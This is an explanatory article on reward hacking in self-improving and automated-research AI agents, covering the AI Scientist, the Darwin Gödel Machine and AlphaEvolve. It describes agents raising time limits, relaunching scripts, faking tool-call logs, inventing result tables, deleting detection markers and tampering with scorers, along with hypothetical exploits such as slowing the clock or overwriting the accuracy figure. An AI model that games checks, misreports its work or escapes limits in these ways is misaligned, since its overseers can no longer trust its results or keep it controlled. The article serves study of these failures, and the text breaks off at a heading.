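# How automated-research and self-improving AI agents have exploited their own objectives

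## How self-improving loops work and how a score can be exploited

Some AI systems carry out research with little human help. They propose an idea, write and run code to test it, and use the result to decide what to try next. Others rewrite parts of their own program and keep the versions that do best on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Since 2024, the builders of several such systems have reported unplanned behaviour, including edits that lengthened a time limit, a log of tests that never ran, and high scores without real improvement. The best-known cases are the AI Scientist (2024), the AI CUDA Engineer (2025) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025). The Japanese company Sakana AI worked on all three.

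### The parts of a loop

Each of these systems is built around a foundation model, a large pretrained model (usually a language model) that does the reasoning and writes the code. The model itself only turns text into more text. It needs surrounding code, called the harness, to open files, run programs and work through a task over many steps. The harness holds the prompts, tools, memory, control flow and logging, and sometimes the scoring. The model and harness together make up an agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attributes a substantial share of what an agent can do to its harness.

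A loop also needs an evaluator, the code that runs a candidate and turns the result into a score, and a selection rule, which uses the scores to decide which candidates the system changes next. Many loops keep an archive of earlier candidates from which the rule can pick a parent. The search is open-ended if the rule keeps many different candidates available, including weak ones, instead of always building on the current best.

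Suppose a designer tells an agent to speed up a program that takes 10 seconds to sort a million numbers into ascending order. The evaluator consists of a correctness test and a timer. A candidate program's score is 10 divided by its running time in seconds, or zero if it fails the test, so the original program scores 1. The evaluator also limits each program to one processor core and stops any run that exceeds 15 seconds, giving it a score of zero.

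Each cycle begins when the selection rule picks a parent from the archive, which at first contains only the original program. The harness puts the parent's code, its score and the designer's instruction into a prompt. The model replies with an edit, such as a better sorting method, and the harness applies it. The evaluator runs the new program, which passes the test and takes 4.0 seconds, for a score of 2.5. The program and its score go into the archive, so the next cycle has two possible parents. The next edit might break the sort and score zero, and the one after might cut the time to 3.2 seconds, for a score of about 3.1. After a few hundred cycles, the designer looks at the top entry in the archive. Until then, the score determines which code survives, and no person needs to have read any of it.

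### What each kind of system can write to

Loops of this sort come in three kinds, and the practical difference between them is which code the model's edits can reach.

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated research system that runs experiments by editing code. The system starts from a template, a small script that trains a model and works as supplied. A coding assistant named Aider changes the script to test an idea, and the system runs it. If the run crashes or takes too long, the system returns the error to Aider, which gets up to four more attempts to fix it. Aider then takes notes and plans the next experiment, for up to five rounds, and finally edits a plotting script to make the figures. The system can therefore edit the experiment itself, including the code that measures and records its results, and Lu and colleagues report that it often collected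 metrics absent from the template. The experiment phase has no single score to maximize, and the immediate pressure is to produce a run that finishes.

Evolutionary code search is more restricted. The loop evolves a separate program and leaves the agent unchanged. The leading example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms and mathematical constructions. Users supply a problem statement, an initial program and an evaluation function, which the system cannot modify, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve. The mathematician Gergely Bérczi, another user, writes in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) that the system can edit only a marked region, the "evolve block", while the code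 that simulates and scores the problem stays fixed.

Some designers tightly restrict what can evolve. In *RadonBench* (2026), a benchmark of geometry problems, only four functions may change. Each program may call a particular geometry routine at most 1,000 times and return at most 32 candidate solutions, and the code that counts the calls lies outside the evolving part. The evaluator then recomputes the score from the returned solutions instead of relying on figures the program reports about itself. The AI CUDA Engineer, which looks for faster code for graphics chips, also evolves programs.

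Self-improvement in the strict sense begins when the loop edits the agent's own harness. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025), the model is frozen, but the agent can change its Python code, which includes its tools, its prompts and the order of its steps. A parent agent examines the logs of its benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code to produce a child. The child then attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive from which parents are chosen. Agents are more likely to be chosen if they score higher and less likely if they already have many children, but every agent keeps some chance. The agents cannot change how the archive is maintained or how parents are chosen.

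Even systems of this kind differ in what they let the agent change. Srikanth and colleagues built a system with two nested loops, in which an inner agent improves code for various tasks and an outer agent rewrites the inner one. The outer agent is allowed to change how the inner agent chooses among its own attempts, but not how the outer loop chooses among agents. The outer loop bases that choice on private scores that the inner agent never sees.

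*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) lists five functions of a harness: running a candidate, evaluating it, selecting among candidates, recording the results, and passing material on to later rounds. It uses "harness tampering" to mean a change that breaks the integrity of any of these functions. The more of them an agent can modify, the more ways it has to get a score it didn't earn.

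### Three routes to an unearned score

An exploit here means a change that raises the score or escapes a limit without achieving what the designers wanted, whether or not it was intentional. An exploit can arise in three ways with the sorting program.

If the correctness test checks only that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before, a program can pass by discarding the input and returning an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. This program takes a thousandth of a second and scores 10,000. Making the evaluator read-only doesn't prevent this, because the program changes nothing outside its own code.

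Users of AlphaEvolve have seen programs exploit the way they were scored. Bäuerle and colleagues report that some programs got high scores by returning a type of value that the evaluation function was not designed to handle. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried the system on 67 problems and describe a "cheating phenomenon" in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. One cause was a verifier that checked only discrete points when a condition, such as being positive, had to hold for the whole function, so violations between those points could be missed. Bérczi wanted a quantity that would decrease as a geometric procedure advanced. Some early candidates used a count of the objects created so far, which tracks how far the procedure has run but has little to do with the geometry. Bérczi restricted what information the programs could access and required identical inputs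 to give identical outputs.

A candidate can also raise its score by tampering with the measurement. Suppose it contains a line that replaces the computer's clock function with one that runs a hundred times too slowly. The program still needs 10 seconds, but the timer records 0.1 and the score is 100. Write access to the evaluator's files makes this easy, but a candidate that runs in the same process as the timer may be able to swap the clock in memory without that access. Wang and colleagues illustrate the same problem in a self-improving agent with a long, mostly harmless edit in which two lines overwrite the agent's accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before the harness saves it.

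The remaining way to exploit the score is to change a limit. A candidate that splits the list into eight parts and raises its allowance from one core to eight might finish in 1.6 seconds, for a score of 6.25, though on one core it is no faster than the original. Candidates can also change the 15-second cut-off. One that needs 18 seconds should score zero, but if it first raises the cut-off to 60 seconds, it scores 0.56. That is worse than the original program, but the candidate stays in the archive as a possible parent.

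| Candidate | Recorded time | Score | Real speed-up on one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 10 s | 1 | 1 |
| Better sorting method | 4 s | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Returns an empty list | 0.001 s | 10,000 | none: it does not sort |
| Slows the clock | 0.1 s | 100 | 1 |
| Takes eight cores | 1.6 s | 6.25 | 1 |
| Raises the cut-off | 18 s | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Of the four changes that beat the original's score, the only legitimate one, a better sorting method, scored lowest. A loop that always builds on its top scorer would discard that method and spend its remaining cycles refining a program that returns nothing. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, gives the designer's first task as writing an "unhackable evaluator" by hand. That is difficult, since even a test that looked as reasonable as the sorting one could be exploited.

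### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Most of this is generally called reward hacking, which Srikanth and colleagues define as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that improves measured performance without a matching improvement in the intended objective. A proxy is the measurable score that a loop optimises in place of what its designers want. Here, the proxy is 10 divided by a recorded time, and the designers want a program that sorts quickly. The raised cut-off fits the definition less well than the empty list does, because the candidate gains little beyond survival. That is one reason to keep the broader word "exploit" for escapes from limits.

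The underlying problem is older than AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised the version now known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks. A benchmark is informative as long as its scores correlate with the ability it is meant to measure, and that correlation weakens once developers optimise for the benchmark.

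*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, repeats David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's list of four ways the link between a score and its goal can break: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional kind needs only random error in the score, with no trick by the agent. Suppose a loop is trying to speed up a program, and the measured time varies by about 5 per cent from run to run. If the loop tries 100 edits that make no difference to the speed, the luckiest will typically look about 12 per cent faster than the original, and the loop will select it. Bäuerle and colleagues saw scores in AlphaEvolve runs creep upward by chance in this way, without real progress.

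In the extremal case, the proxy matches the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Among normal sorting programs, the fastest one to pass the weak test is the best, but the test fails once the search reaches programs that do not sort. *Embedded Agency* points out that this failure may be invisible under weak optimisation and then appear with little warning as the optimisation grows stronger. Fifty cycles without an exploit are therefore weak evidence that the five-hundredth will be free of one. The slowed clock is closer to the causal mechanism, because it changes the recorded time without changing the running time. In the adversarial mechanism, a second party games the measure to serve its own goals.

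The harm from exploiting a score depends on the size of the errors that a search can find. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. In the sorting example, a 5 per cent error can mislead a loop only a little, whereas one rare candidate with a false score of 10,000 outranks any correctly scored program. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal, and found that when both have light tails, the nature of the effect does not change.

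### From proof to test results

A system might avoid these problems by requiring more than a score before it changes itself. The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) described in *Gödel Machines*. It is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

The machine begins with a utility function, typically the reward it can expect over the rest of its lifetime:

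u = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) ]

where r is the reward at each step, T is the end of the machine's life and E is the expected value. It also begins with axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its utility function and its own initial code. While one part of the program gets on with the task, another searches through possible rewrites and possible proofs. It carries out a rewrite only once it has proved that doing so now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine does not jump at the first small gain.

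This proof requirement is very hard to meet. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine must miss some real improvements. With limited time and memory, it must miss many more. Zhang and colleagues give an example: a new testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on the task and how the agent's model was trained, and nobody can prove which. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's own account of the project, calls the proof assumption impractical. The Darwin Gödel Machine drops it and evaluates a changed agent only by its performance on a benchmark. Schmidhuber had already used a results-based test before 2003, in a "success-story algorithm" that undid a system's changes to itself unless faster reward had followed them.

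Requiring proof does not prevent reward hacking, because the Gödel machine's proofs are only as good as the utility function they concern. If that function were the score used for the sorting program, a proof in favour of the empty list would be valid. Schmidhuber notes that the machine may replace its utility function only if the new one is provably better by the standards of the old, so the rule also protects a badly chosen function. He also describes environments in which a machine earns the most reward by becoming "dumb", repeating one rewarding action for ever and deleting most of its software, including the proof searcher. Proof does rule out changes that fail to raise expected utility as the axioms define it. Systems that rely on benchmarks lose that guarantee, and can also exploit weak tests, faulty timers and limits they are able to edit.

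There are four common ways to explain an exploit in a real loop. The first is evasion of limits, in which the agent removes a constraint that keeps it from succeeding. Sakana AI encouraged this reading when it described the AI Scientist as modifying and launching "its own execution script". The second is confused coding, in which a model with unclear instructions edits a time limit as it would any other line, because nothing has marked that line as off limits. The third is selection, since a loop that keeps whatever scores well will keep exploits too. Zhang and colleagues warn that a loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine's could amplify misalignment over the generations if its benchmarks fail to measure something important. The fourth, which the AI CUDA Engineer highlights, is a bug in the evaluator that its builders can repair.

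## The AI Scientist: evading limits or confused coding

Sakana AI and researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia released the AI Scientist in August 2024. In one paragraph near the end of their paper, Lu and colleagues reported that the system had relaunched its own experiment, used nearly a terabyte of storage, tried to extend a time limit and imported unfamiliar software. Some readers took this as an early sign of AI systems seeking resources, while others read the released code and concluded that a language model had misread a badly written prompt.

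### From an idea to a reviewed paper

The AI Scientist starts from a small working program on a machine learning topic and produces complete research papers for less than $15 each. It first prompts a language model to act as "an ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a ...". The model responds with an idea, a plan for testing it, and its own ratings of how interesting, feasible and novel the idea is. The AI Scientist then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and drops any idea too close to published work.

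The system then runs the experiments, and Aider edits the script before each one. Aider writes the paper section by section from its own notes and figures, while the system searches for references in up to 20 rounds. Finally, a reviewer built on the language model GPT-4o grades the paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Lu and colleagues tested this reviewer on 500 past conference submissions. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones) was 65 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for human reviewers in an earlier study.

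The designers can feed these grades back into the brainstorming, which gives the system a score to optimise. But all four episodes occurred during the experiments, where the grades are not used and a script mainly has to finish running.

Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with four language models on three topics, including small language models and "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. On those two topics, 352 of the system's ideas passed the novelty search, but only 209 got through the experiments. Aider therefore routinely had to repair scripts that had crashed or timed out.

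The dispute turns on which files the model could edit:

| File | What it does | Could the model edit it? |
|---|---|---|
| experiment.py | Trains a network and saves the results | Yes |
| plot.py | Draws the figures | Yes |
| notes.txt | Holds notes for the write-up | Yes |
| template.tex | Holds the text of the paper | Yes |
| perform_experiments.py | Prompts Aider, runs each version of experiment.py and stops it after two hours | Apparently not |

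The last row describes the code that Sakana AI released. The episodes may have happened on an earlier version.

In an appendix, Lu and colleagues print the prompt that instructed Aider in this phase. It contains the idea, the baseline results, the maximum number of runs and the command that starts experiment.py. According to the prompt, "we will run the command" after each change, and the proposed change "MUST USE THIS COMMAND FORMAT", with no extra arguments. The prompt contains no mention of a time limit.

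### The four episodes

In one run, the model added a line to experiment.py that made the operating system start the script again. The new copy contained the same line, so each copy launched another, and Python processes multiplied until someone stopped them. Sakana AI published a screenshot of the edit with the model's explanation that it would "ensure the next experiment is automatically started after the current one completes".

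In another run, the model edited the script to save a checkpoint, a copy of the network's current state, after every update step. Researchers usually save checkpoints only occasionally, because training can take thousands of steps. The saved checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte of storage. The builders published no explanation from the model for this edit.

Each experiment had a time limit of 7,200 seconds, or two hours. More than once, when an experiment ran over, the model tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Sakana AI's screenshot of one case includes the line "Run 2 timed out after 7200 seconds". The model proposed changing experiment.py to "increase the timeout limit or add a mechanism to handle timeouts". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning, adds that the edit raised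 the limit from two hours to four. Two of its authors also worked on the AI Scientist. The builders describe these edits as attempts and do not report that any experiment ran past two hours as a result.

In the fourth and least substantial episode, the model occasionally imported Python libraries that the builders did not recognise. This is a security concern because importing a library runs someone else's code, but Lu and colleagues neither name the libraries nor report any harm. They also do not say how often any of the episodes occurred or which of the four language models made the edits.

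The paper describes two other problems that are closer to reward hacking in the usual sense but received much less attention. In the language-modelling experiments, a network learns to predict the next character of a text. A few of the system's ideas leaked information about later characters into the prediction, which improved the measured result without making the network better at the task.

The other problem came from an early version of a prompt, which required every paper to include ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. When the system did not run them, it sometimes invented an entire table of results. Lu and colleagues resolved this by instructing the model to include only results it had directly observed.

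### Did it modify its own code?

The technology site Ars Technica covered the release under the headline *Research AI model unexpectedly modified its own code to extend runtime* (2024). The wording follows Sakana AI's announcement that the system "tried to modify its own code to extend the timeout period".

The published edits that the AI Scientist made to "its own code" were to experiment.py, the script that the designers had asked the model to change. None of them changed the language model itself, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, or the harness. Edits to the harness would be serious, because a system that can rewrite its harness can rewrite the rules it works under.

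The relaunch caused a similar misunderstanding. Lu and colleagues write that the model's code made a system call "to relaunch itself". The call started more copies of the experiment script, which trains a small neural network. Neither the language model nor the rest of the AI Scientist was running in those processes, but some readers pictured an AI making copies of itself.

The headline is right that the system unexpectedly edited code to run for longer, but it is misleading about which code. The AI Scientist was not a self-improvement loop, so an edit to one experiment did not change how the system would approach the next idea. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, an edit to the agent carries over to its descendants.

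### The case for alarm

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, described the system in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* (2024) as seeking "More compute, more storage, more copies of itself" in order "to write the science paper". He saw this as a case of instrumental convergence.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to share some intermediate ones, because most goals are easier to reach with more resources and fewer restrictions. A system built to cure a disease and a system built to win at chess both have a reason to acquire computing power and to prevent anyone from switching them off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an argument of this kind in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the idea. If it is right, a sufficiently competent system with a harmless goal would behave as if it desired power, even if its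 designers had not built in that desire.

The AI Scientist looks like a good illustration of instrumental convergence. Its goal was to write papers, and nobody had asked it to acquire computing time. When a limit got in the way, the screenshot shows that the model identified the limit as the problem and proposed raising it. It could have shortened the experiment instead, but it didn't. The system's clumsiness doesn't count for much against this reading, because instrumental convergence concerns what is useful for reaching a goal and can apply to a system that has no malice and only a crude grasp of its situation.

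Mowshowitz did not think that this system was dangerous. He called the episodes a "harmless toy example" and welcomed them because they showed a predicted problem while it did little damage. A more capable system that behaved the same way, and had access to more than a research group's computers, could be dangerous.

Mowshowitz also quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies long-term risks. Sandberg was reminded of EURISKO, a program from the late 1970s that could modify its own rules, and said that self-modifying systems are hard to stabilise. But Sandberg was unsure whether the time-limit edit was a real case of instrumental convergence, and thought much depended on how well the system understood what it was trying to do.

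### The case for confusion

A commenter on the post, who writes under the name nostalgebraist, went through the released code and came to nearly the opposite view.

The time-limit edit in the screenshot changes a line in experiment.py that compares the current time with a variable called "og_t0". The released templates use a variable of that name to record how long training takes, but none of them uses it to stop a run. The time limit in the released code works differently and is in perform_experiments.py, which the model apparently cannot edit or perhaps even see. The screenshots also don't match anything in the experiment logs that Sakana AI released. The commenter nostalgebraist inferred from this that an earlier version of experiment.py had contained its own time limit, next to the code for training the network, and that the model had edited that limit. They filed a public request for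 clarification with the project.

If the inference is correct, the designers asked the model to edit a file full of settings, and it changed one of them. Nothing in the released prompts marks the time limit as special. Neither those prompts nor the text that Aider adds explains that one program runs the experiments and another program is the experiment. In nostalgebraist's terms, changing the limit was a move within the game, because the limit was not "a rule of the game the AI is playing".

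On this account, the relaunch has a simpler explanation, which is that the model misread the prompt. "We will run the command" meant that a separate program would run it and the model did not need to. A reader who cannot see that program might think the change to the code should cause the command to run. The capitalised sentence makes this misreading more likely. It was meant to keep the edited script compatible with the command, but "use this command format" sounds like an instruction to issue the command. The model's own explanation, that the next experiment would now start automatically, fits this misreading well, and the model may have been trying to follow its instructions.

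Nostalgebraist saw the checkpoints as only a waste of time and disk space. There was also no sandbox for the system to break out of. Lu and colleagues wrote that their implementation had "minimal direct sandboxing".

The released code is not the code in the screenshot, and nostalgebraist acknowledged this gap in the case. The earlier script might have contained a comment next to the time limit that warned against changes, and nobody outside the project could check.

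Another commenter on the post compared the model to a junior engineer who gets a failing test to pass by raising its time limit. Such an engineer is usually not trying to deceive anyone, but has mistaken the goal for passing the test rather than showing that the code works. To this commenter, the model's explanations sounded like those of someone who had a shallow understanding of the task and did the first thing that came to mind.

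### Could the model have known?

The screenshot refers to a time-out after 7,200 seconds, so the model was working with text that showed there was a limit and how long it was. But the released prompts don't include who set the limit, why, or whether the model was allowed to change it.

The prompt does include other constraints. It sets a maximum number of runs and gives the command format in capitals. A reader could reasonably conclude that the designers had listed the things they cared about and that time was not one of them.

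A careful human engineer, however, would probably have guessed that the two-hour limit was there for a reason, since computing time costs money. The engineer would have tried a smaller experiment first, or asked. Aider had nobody to ask, because the pipeline runs without people. Still, the edit shows poor judgement about what the designers wanted, even if it broke no written rule. A language model of 2024 may not have been able to work this out. One reply on the post pointed out that these models were generally bad at situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and of their circumstances.

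Another incident in the same paper makes it harder to infer a motive from the edit. The builders had forgotten to create a results folder in the grokking template, so the experiments could not save their output. In every run that went on to produce a paper, the model noticed the mistake and fixed it. Lu and colleagues list this among the "unexpected positive results from the lack of guardrails". Yet for a model working on the script, the missing folder and the time limit are much the same kind of problem, because each produces an error that an edit to the code might remove. The difference is in what the designers wanted, which they had left out of the prompt in both cases.

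A tendency to remove whatever stops the script would therefore explain both the helpful edit and the unwelcome one. That is compatible with a weak version of instrumental convergence, in which a system removes obstacles because doing so gets the task done. It does not support the stronger version, in which a system recognises that people have restricted it and works around them. A more mundane explanation than even the weak version is that the harness sent time-outs to Aider as errors to fix, and Aider tried to fix them.

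The other episodes fit resource-seeking poorly. Instrumental convergence predicts that a system will acquire resources because they are useful to it, but the endless relaunching crashed the experiment it was supposed to advance, and the terabyte of checkpoints contributed nothing to a paper. Of the four episodes, only the time-limit edit looks like an attempt to get something helpful. But if an outside program was also enforcing the two-hour limit, as in the released code, no change to experiment.py could have gained more time.

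Selection on a score explains little here. The AI Scientist keeps an archive of ideas but does not evolve successive versions of itself, and each experiment gets only a few attempts. The retry rule has a faint selection effect because the system moves on once a script finishes, whether the edit made the script run faster or raised a limit.

The evidence favours confused coding as the explanation for the relaunch and the checkpoints. For the time limit, it favours something between confusion and indifference, because the model treated the limit as an obstacle and showed no sign that it understood that somebody had chosen it.

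### Whether the motive matters

The commenter who compared the system to a junior engineer did not think the comparison settled the matter. Whether the system fully understands its situation or naively sees a human-made barrier as an obstacle to the green tick, the commenter wrote, "the end result is still misaligned behavior".

A case from Dharna and colleagues supports this. Researchers trained a neural network to control the superheated plasma in an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland. To the physicists' surprise, it kept the plasma stable, partly by using magnetic coils intended for a different purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the reactor that the physicists asked the researchers never to use the controller again. The network had no language or concept of a rule. It had learned what earned reward, and nobody had included the strain in its objective. The reactor would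 have been at the same risk whatever was happening inside the controller. The researchers removed the coils from the network's control and retrained it.

Someone who shares nostalgebraist's view could object to the word "misaligned" on the grounds that if the designers asked the model to edit a file and it did, the fault is in the request. Whether the behaviour was misaligned depends on whether it is judged by what the designers said or by what they would have wanted. The behaviour was clearly misaligned by the second standard, since Lu and colleagues describe the time-limit edits as "bypassing the experimenter's imposed constraints".

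The motive matters more for deciding what to do next. A clearer prompt should help if the model was confused, as it did with the invented ablation tables, and more capable models should make the mistake less often. But if a model would raise the limit even after its designers told it not to, a clearer prompt won't be enough, and greater capability could make the problem worse. The AI Scientist episodes don't show which explanation is right, because there is no record that anyone told the model to leave the limit alone. In a later and more telling case, an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers its designers used to detect faked tool use.

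Confusion is a much weaker explanation for some recent conduct. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a group of OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents had worked together on ways to fool or tamper with the benchmark's scorer, often after receiving tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Hundreds of them later joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised this as outside the scope of their tasks, so a misread prompt cannot explain it. These models were far more capable than the ones in the AI Scientist, so their conduct is weak evidence about what happened in 2024, but it does show that agents have evaded limits with some understanding of them.

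### How the builders' account changed

In 2024, Sakana AI presented the episodes humorously under the heading "The AI Scientist Bloopers", but the paper cited them as a reason for strict sandboxing.

The peer-reviewed version, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026), still allows each template-based experiment 7,200 seconds, but neither the article nor its methods section mentions the relaunch, the checkpoints, the attempts to extend the limit or the unfamiliar libraries. It mostly discusses risks to science and scientists, such as a flood of machine-written papers and the loss of research jobs. It also mentions unethical or dangerous experiments and, in one general sentence, calls for research to ensure that open-ended AI "proceeds safely and in alignment with human values".

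*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a version of the same work with its supplement attached, provides some indirect evidence. It reprints the experiment prompt, which still contains the ambiguous sentences about the command. It also prints one template's experiment.py in full. The script measures how long training takes but contains no time limit, which agrees with nostalgebraist's description of the released templates.

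The supplement also describes a newer version of the AI Scientist that writes its experiments from scratch. This version addresses the kind of trouble seen in 2024 by restricting the generated code's file access to a separate working folder for each run. It also gives the language model more freedom, by letting it choose the metrics for comparing the code with a baseline. The code must outperform that baseline before the system moves from tuning an experiment to the main research. The metrics are fixed before the experiments begin, so the model cannot change them to suit a result, but it could still choose metrics that make the baseline easy to beat.

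The episodes appear again, in stronger language, in Dharna and colleagues' August 2026 collection. In a section headed "The AI Scientist Breaks Out of Constraints", the builders write that the system "occasionally tried sneaky ways to run code for longer". They also state that it ran its code "within a controlled sandbox", which is hard to reconcile with the "minimal direct sandboxing" of the 2024 paper. The earlier description deserves more weight, because the builders wrote it soon after the events, to admit a weakness in their own system and warn people who were about to run the code.

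The 2026 account reprints the two screenshots from 2024 but not the rest of the script or a log of either run. The full script and logs would show where the time limit came from and whether a comment beside it warned against changing it.

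## The Darwin Gödel Machine: gaming as a result of selection

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper includes the edit in which one agent removed markers that the agents had been told to leave alone. Because the system also favours high-scoring agents over many rounds, it is a better case than the AI Scientist for studying whether selection produces exploits.

### One turn of the loop

Zhang and colleagues start with one simple coding agent. It has one tool for running terminal commands and another for viewing and editing files. The second tool can edit a file only by overwriting all of it. The loop then runs for 80 iterations.

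Each iteration starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. Every agent there has a weight, and its chance of becoming the parent is its share of the total:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the fraction of benchmark tasks the agent solves, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent with no children gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves half the tasks and 0.047 if it solves a fifth, so the loop picks the weaker agent about a tenth as often. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05, close to the weaker agent's. An agent with a perfect score is no longer eligible for selection.

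Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses what to improve. It reads the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the attempted fix, and the benchmark's private tests and their results. It is instructed to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, written as a feature request. The parent then carries out the request on its own code, and the changed copy is the child. The agents cannot alter the diagnosis step. *HyperAgents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a successor from an overlapping team, treats such fixed mechanisms as a limit on how fast these systems can improve.

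Showing o1 the private tests makes cheating possible, because o1 could pass on the answers and the parent could write them into its code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and they inspected the logs and code changes by hand. They found no sign that any agent had memorised particular tests.

The child first attempts 10 tasks, which mainly test whether it can still edit code. If it can, the SWE-bench version of the loop gives it 50 more. A child that solves over 40 per cent of those 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140. Testing in stages saves money, since a single run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks. Just over half of the children in the SWE-bench run could still edit code and entered the archive, and the loop discarded the rest.

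An agent also cannot change the language model, the archive or how parents are chosen, and everything runs in a sandbox with a strict time limit. But an agent can edit the code that records its own tool calls, and one experiment used those records to calculate the score.

### Results of the main runs

The main runs used two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems reported in Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Polyglot contains smaller exercises in several programming languages. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot.

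The changes behind these gains look like ordinary engineering. One descendant could replace specific text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Later ones made several attempts at a task and used a model to pick the best.

The Polyglot result also shows that selection can inflate a score even when nothing has gone wrong. During the run, the loop tested agents on at most 50 Polyglot tasks, where the best agent scored 38.0 per cent, compared with 14.0 for the original. The same agent scored 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared, probably because the loop had picked the agent that happened to suit those 50 tasks.

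### The invented test logs

While working on the system, Zhang and colleagues noticed that its model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes faked tool calls. A real tool call is a structured request that the harness carries out. In these cases, Claude wrote both the request and its result as ordinary text, and no tool ran.

In the one example the paper prints, Claude says it will run the tests for part of Django, a framework for building websites. It then writes out a log in which all six tests pass in a thousandth of a second. It explains that this speed is expected because the tests only imitate the real database program, and concludes that it has fixed and verified the problem.

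In their paper, Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination and link it to very long contexts that contain a long record of earlier tool calls. Sakana AI instead gives it as an example of the system having "hacked its reward function". The company adds that the fake log became part of the model's context, so the agent later treated its changes as having passed the tests.

The paper's description fits better. SWE-bench scores an agent by running private tests on the code it leaves behind, and a made-up log cannot make those tests pass, so the fake log did not exploit the benchmark. It is more likely to lower the score, because an agent that thinks it has finished stops looking for bugs. The failure also occurs without any self-improvement loop. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) describes agents that simulate a tool's output instead of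 calling the tool, which it calls "tool bypass". Claude might have picked up the habit in training, if confident reports of passing tests earned it reward, but neither account offers evidence of that.

### An experiment to remove the hallucinations

Zhang and colleagues then applied the Darwin Gödel Machine to the problem. They kept the loop but scored agents only on not faking their tool use, instead of on solving coding tasks.

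To detect faked tool calls, the designers had the harness write markers into the log whenever a tool actually ran. The detector then searched for these markers in the text Claude had written. Only the harness was supposed to write them, so a marker in Claude's text meant that Claude had imitated the record of a tool call. The method relies on the model copying what it has seen, so it works only if the markers appear in the records the model reads.

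Each task was worth up to 2 points. An agent earned the first point if its log contained no faked tool use, and the second if Claude had also used tools in every call. Without the second requirement, an agent could have scored full marks by never using a tool. An agent's final score was its average over three SWE-bench tasks, which the designers considered enough because an agent that hallucinates on one task will probably do so on others. They hid the checking functions from the agents because they had seen more exploits when the agents could read them.

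The loop ran for 150 iterations and produced two agents that stood out. Node 96, named for its place in the archive, scored 1.67, equivalent to averaging full marks on two tasks and half marks on a third. Its ancestors had first improved the logging so that the agent could tell when a tool call was fake. Later changes were attempted remedies, such as deleting a fake call from Claude's text when no tool had run.

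Zhang and colleagues count node 96 as a partial solution without an exploit. That seems fair, although deleting fake calls is close to an exploit. It helps because a deleted log can no longer mislead the agent. But it also removes the text that the detector searches, so the score would rise even if Claude hallucinated as often as before. Whether it counts as a fix depends on whether the designers wanted Claude to stop inventing tool calls or wanted the agent to stop relying on them.

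### How node 114 got a perfect score

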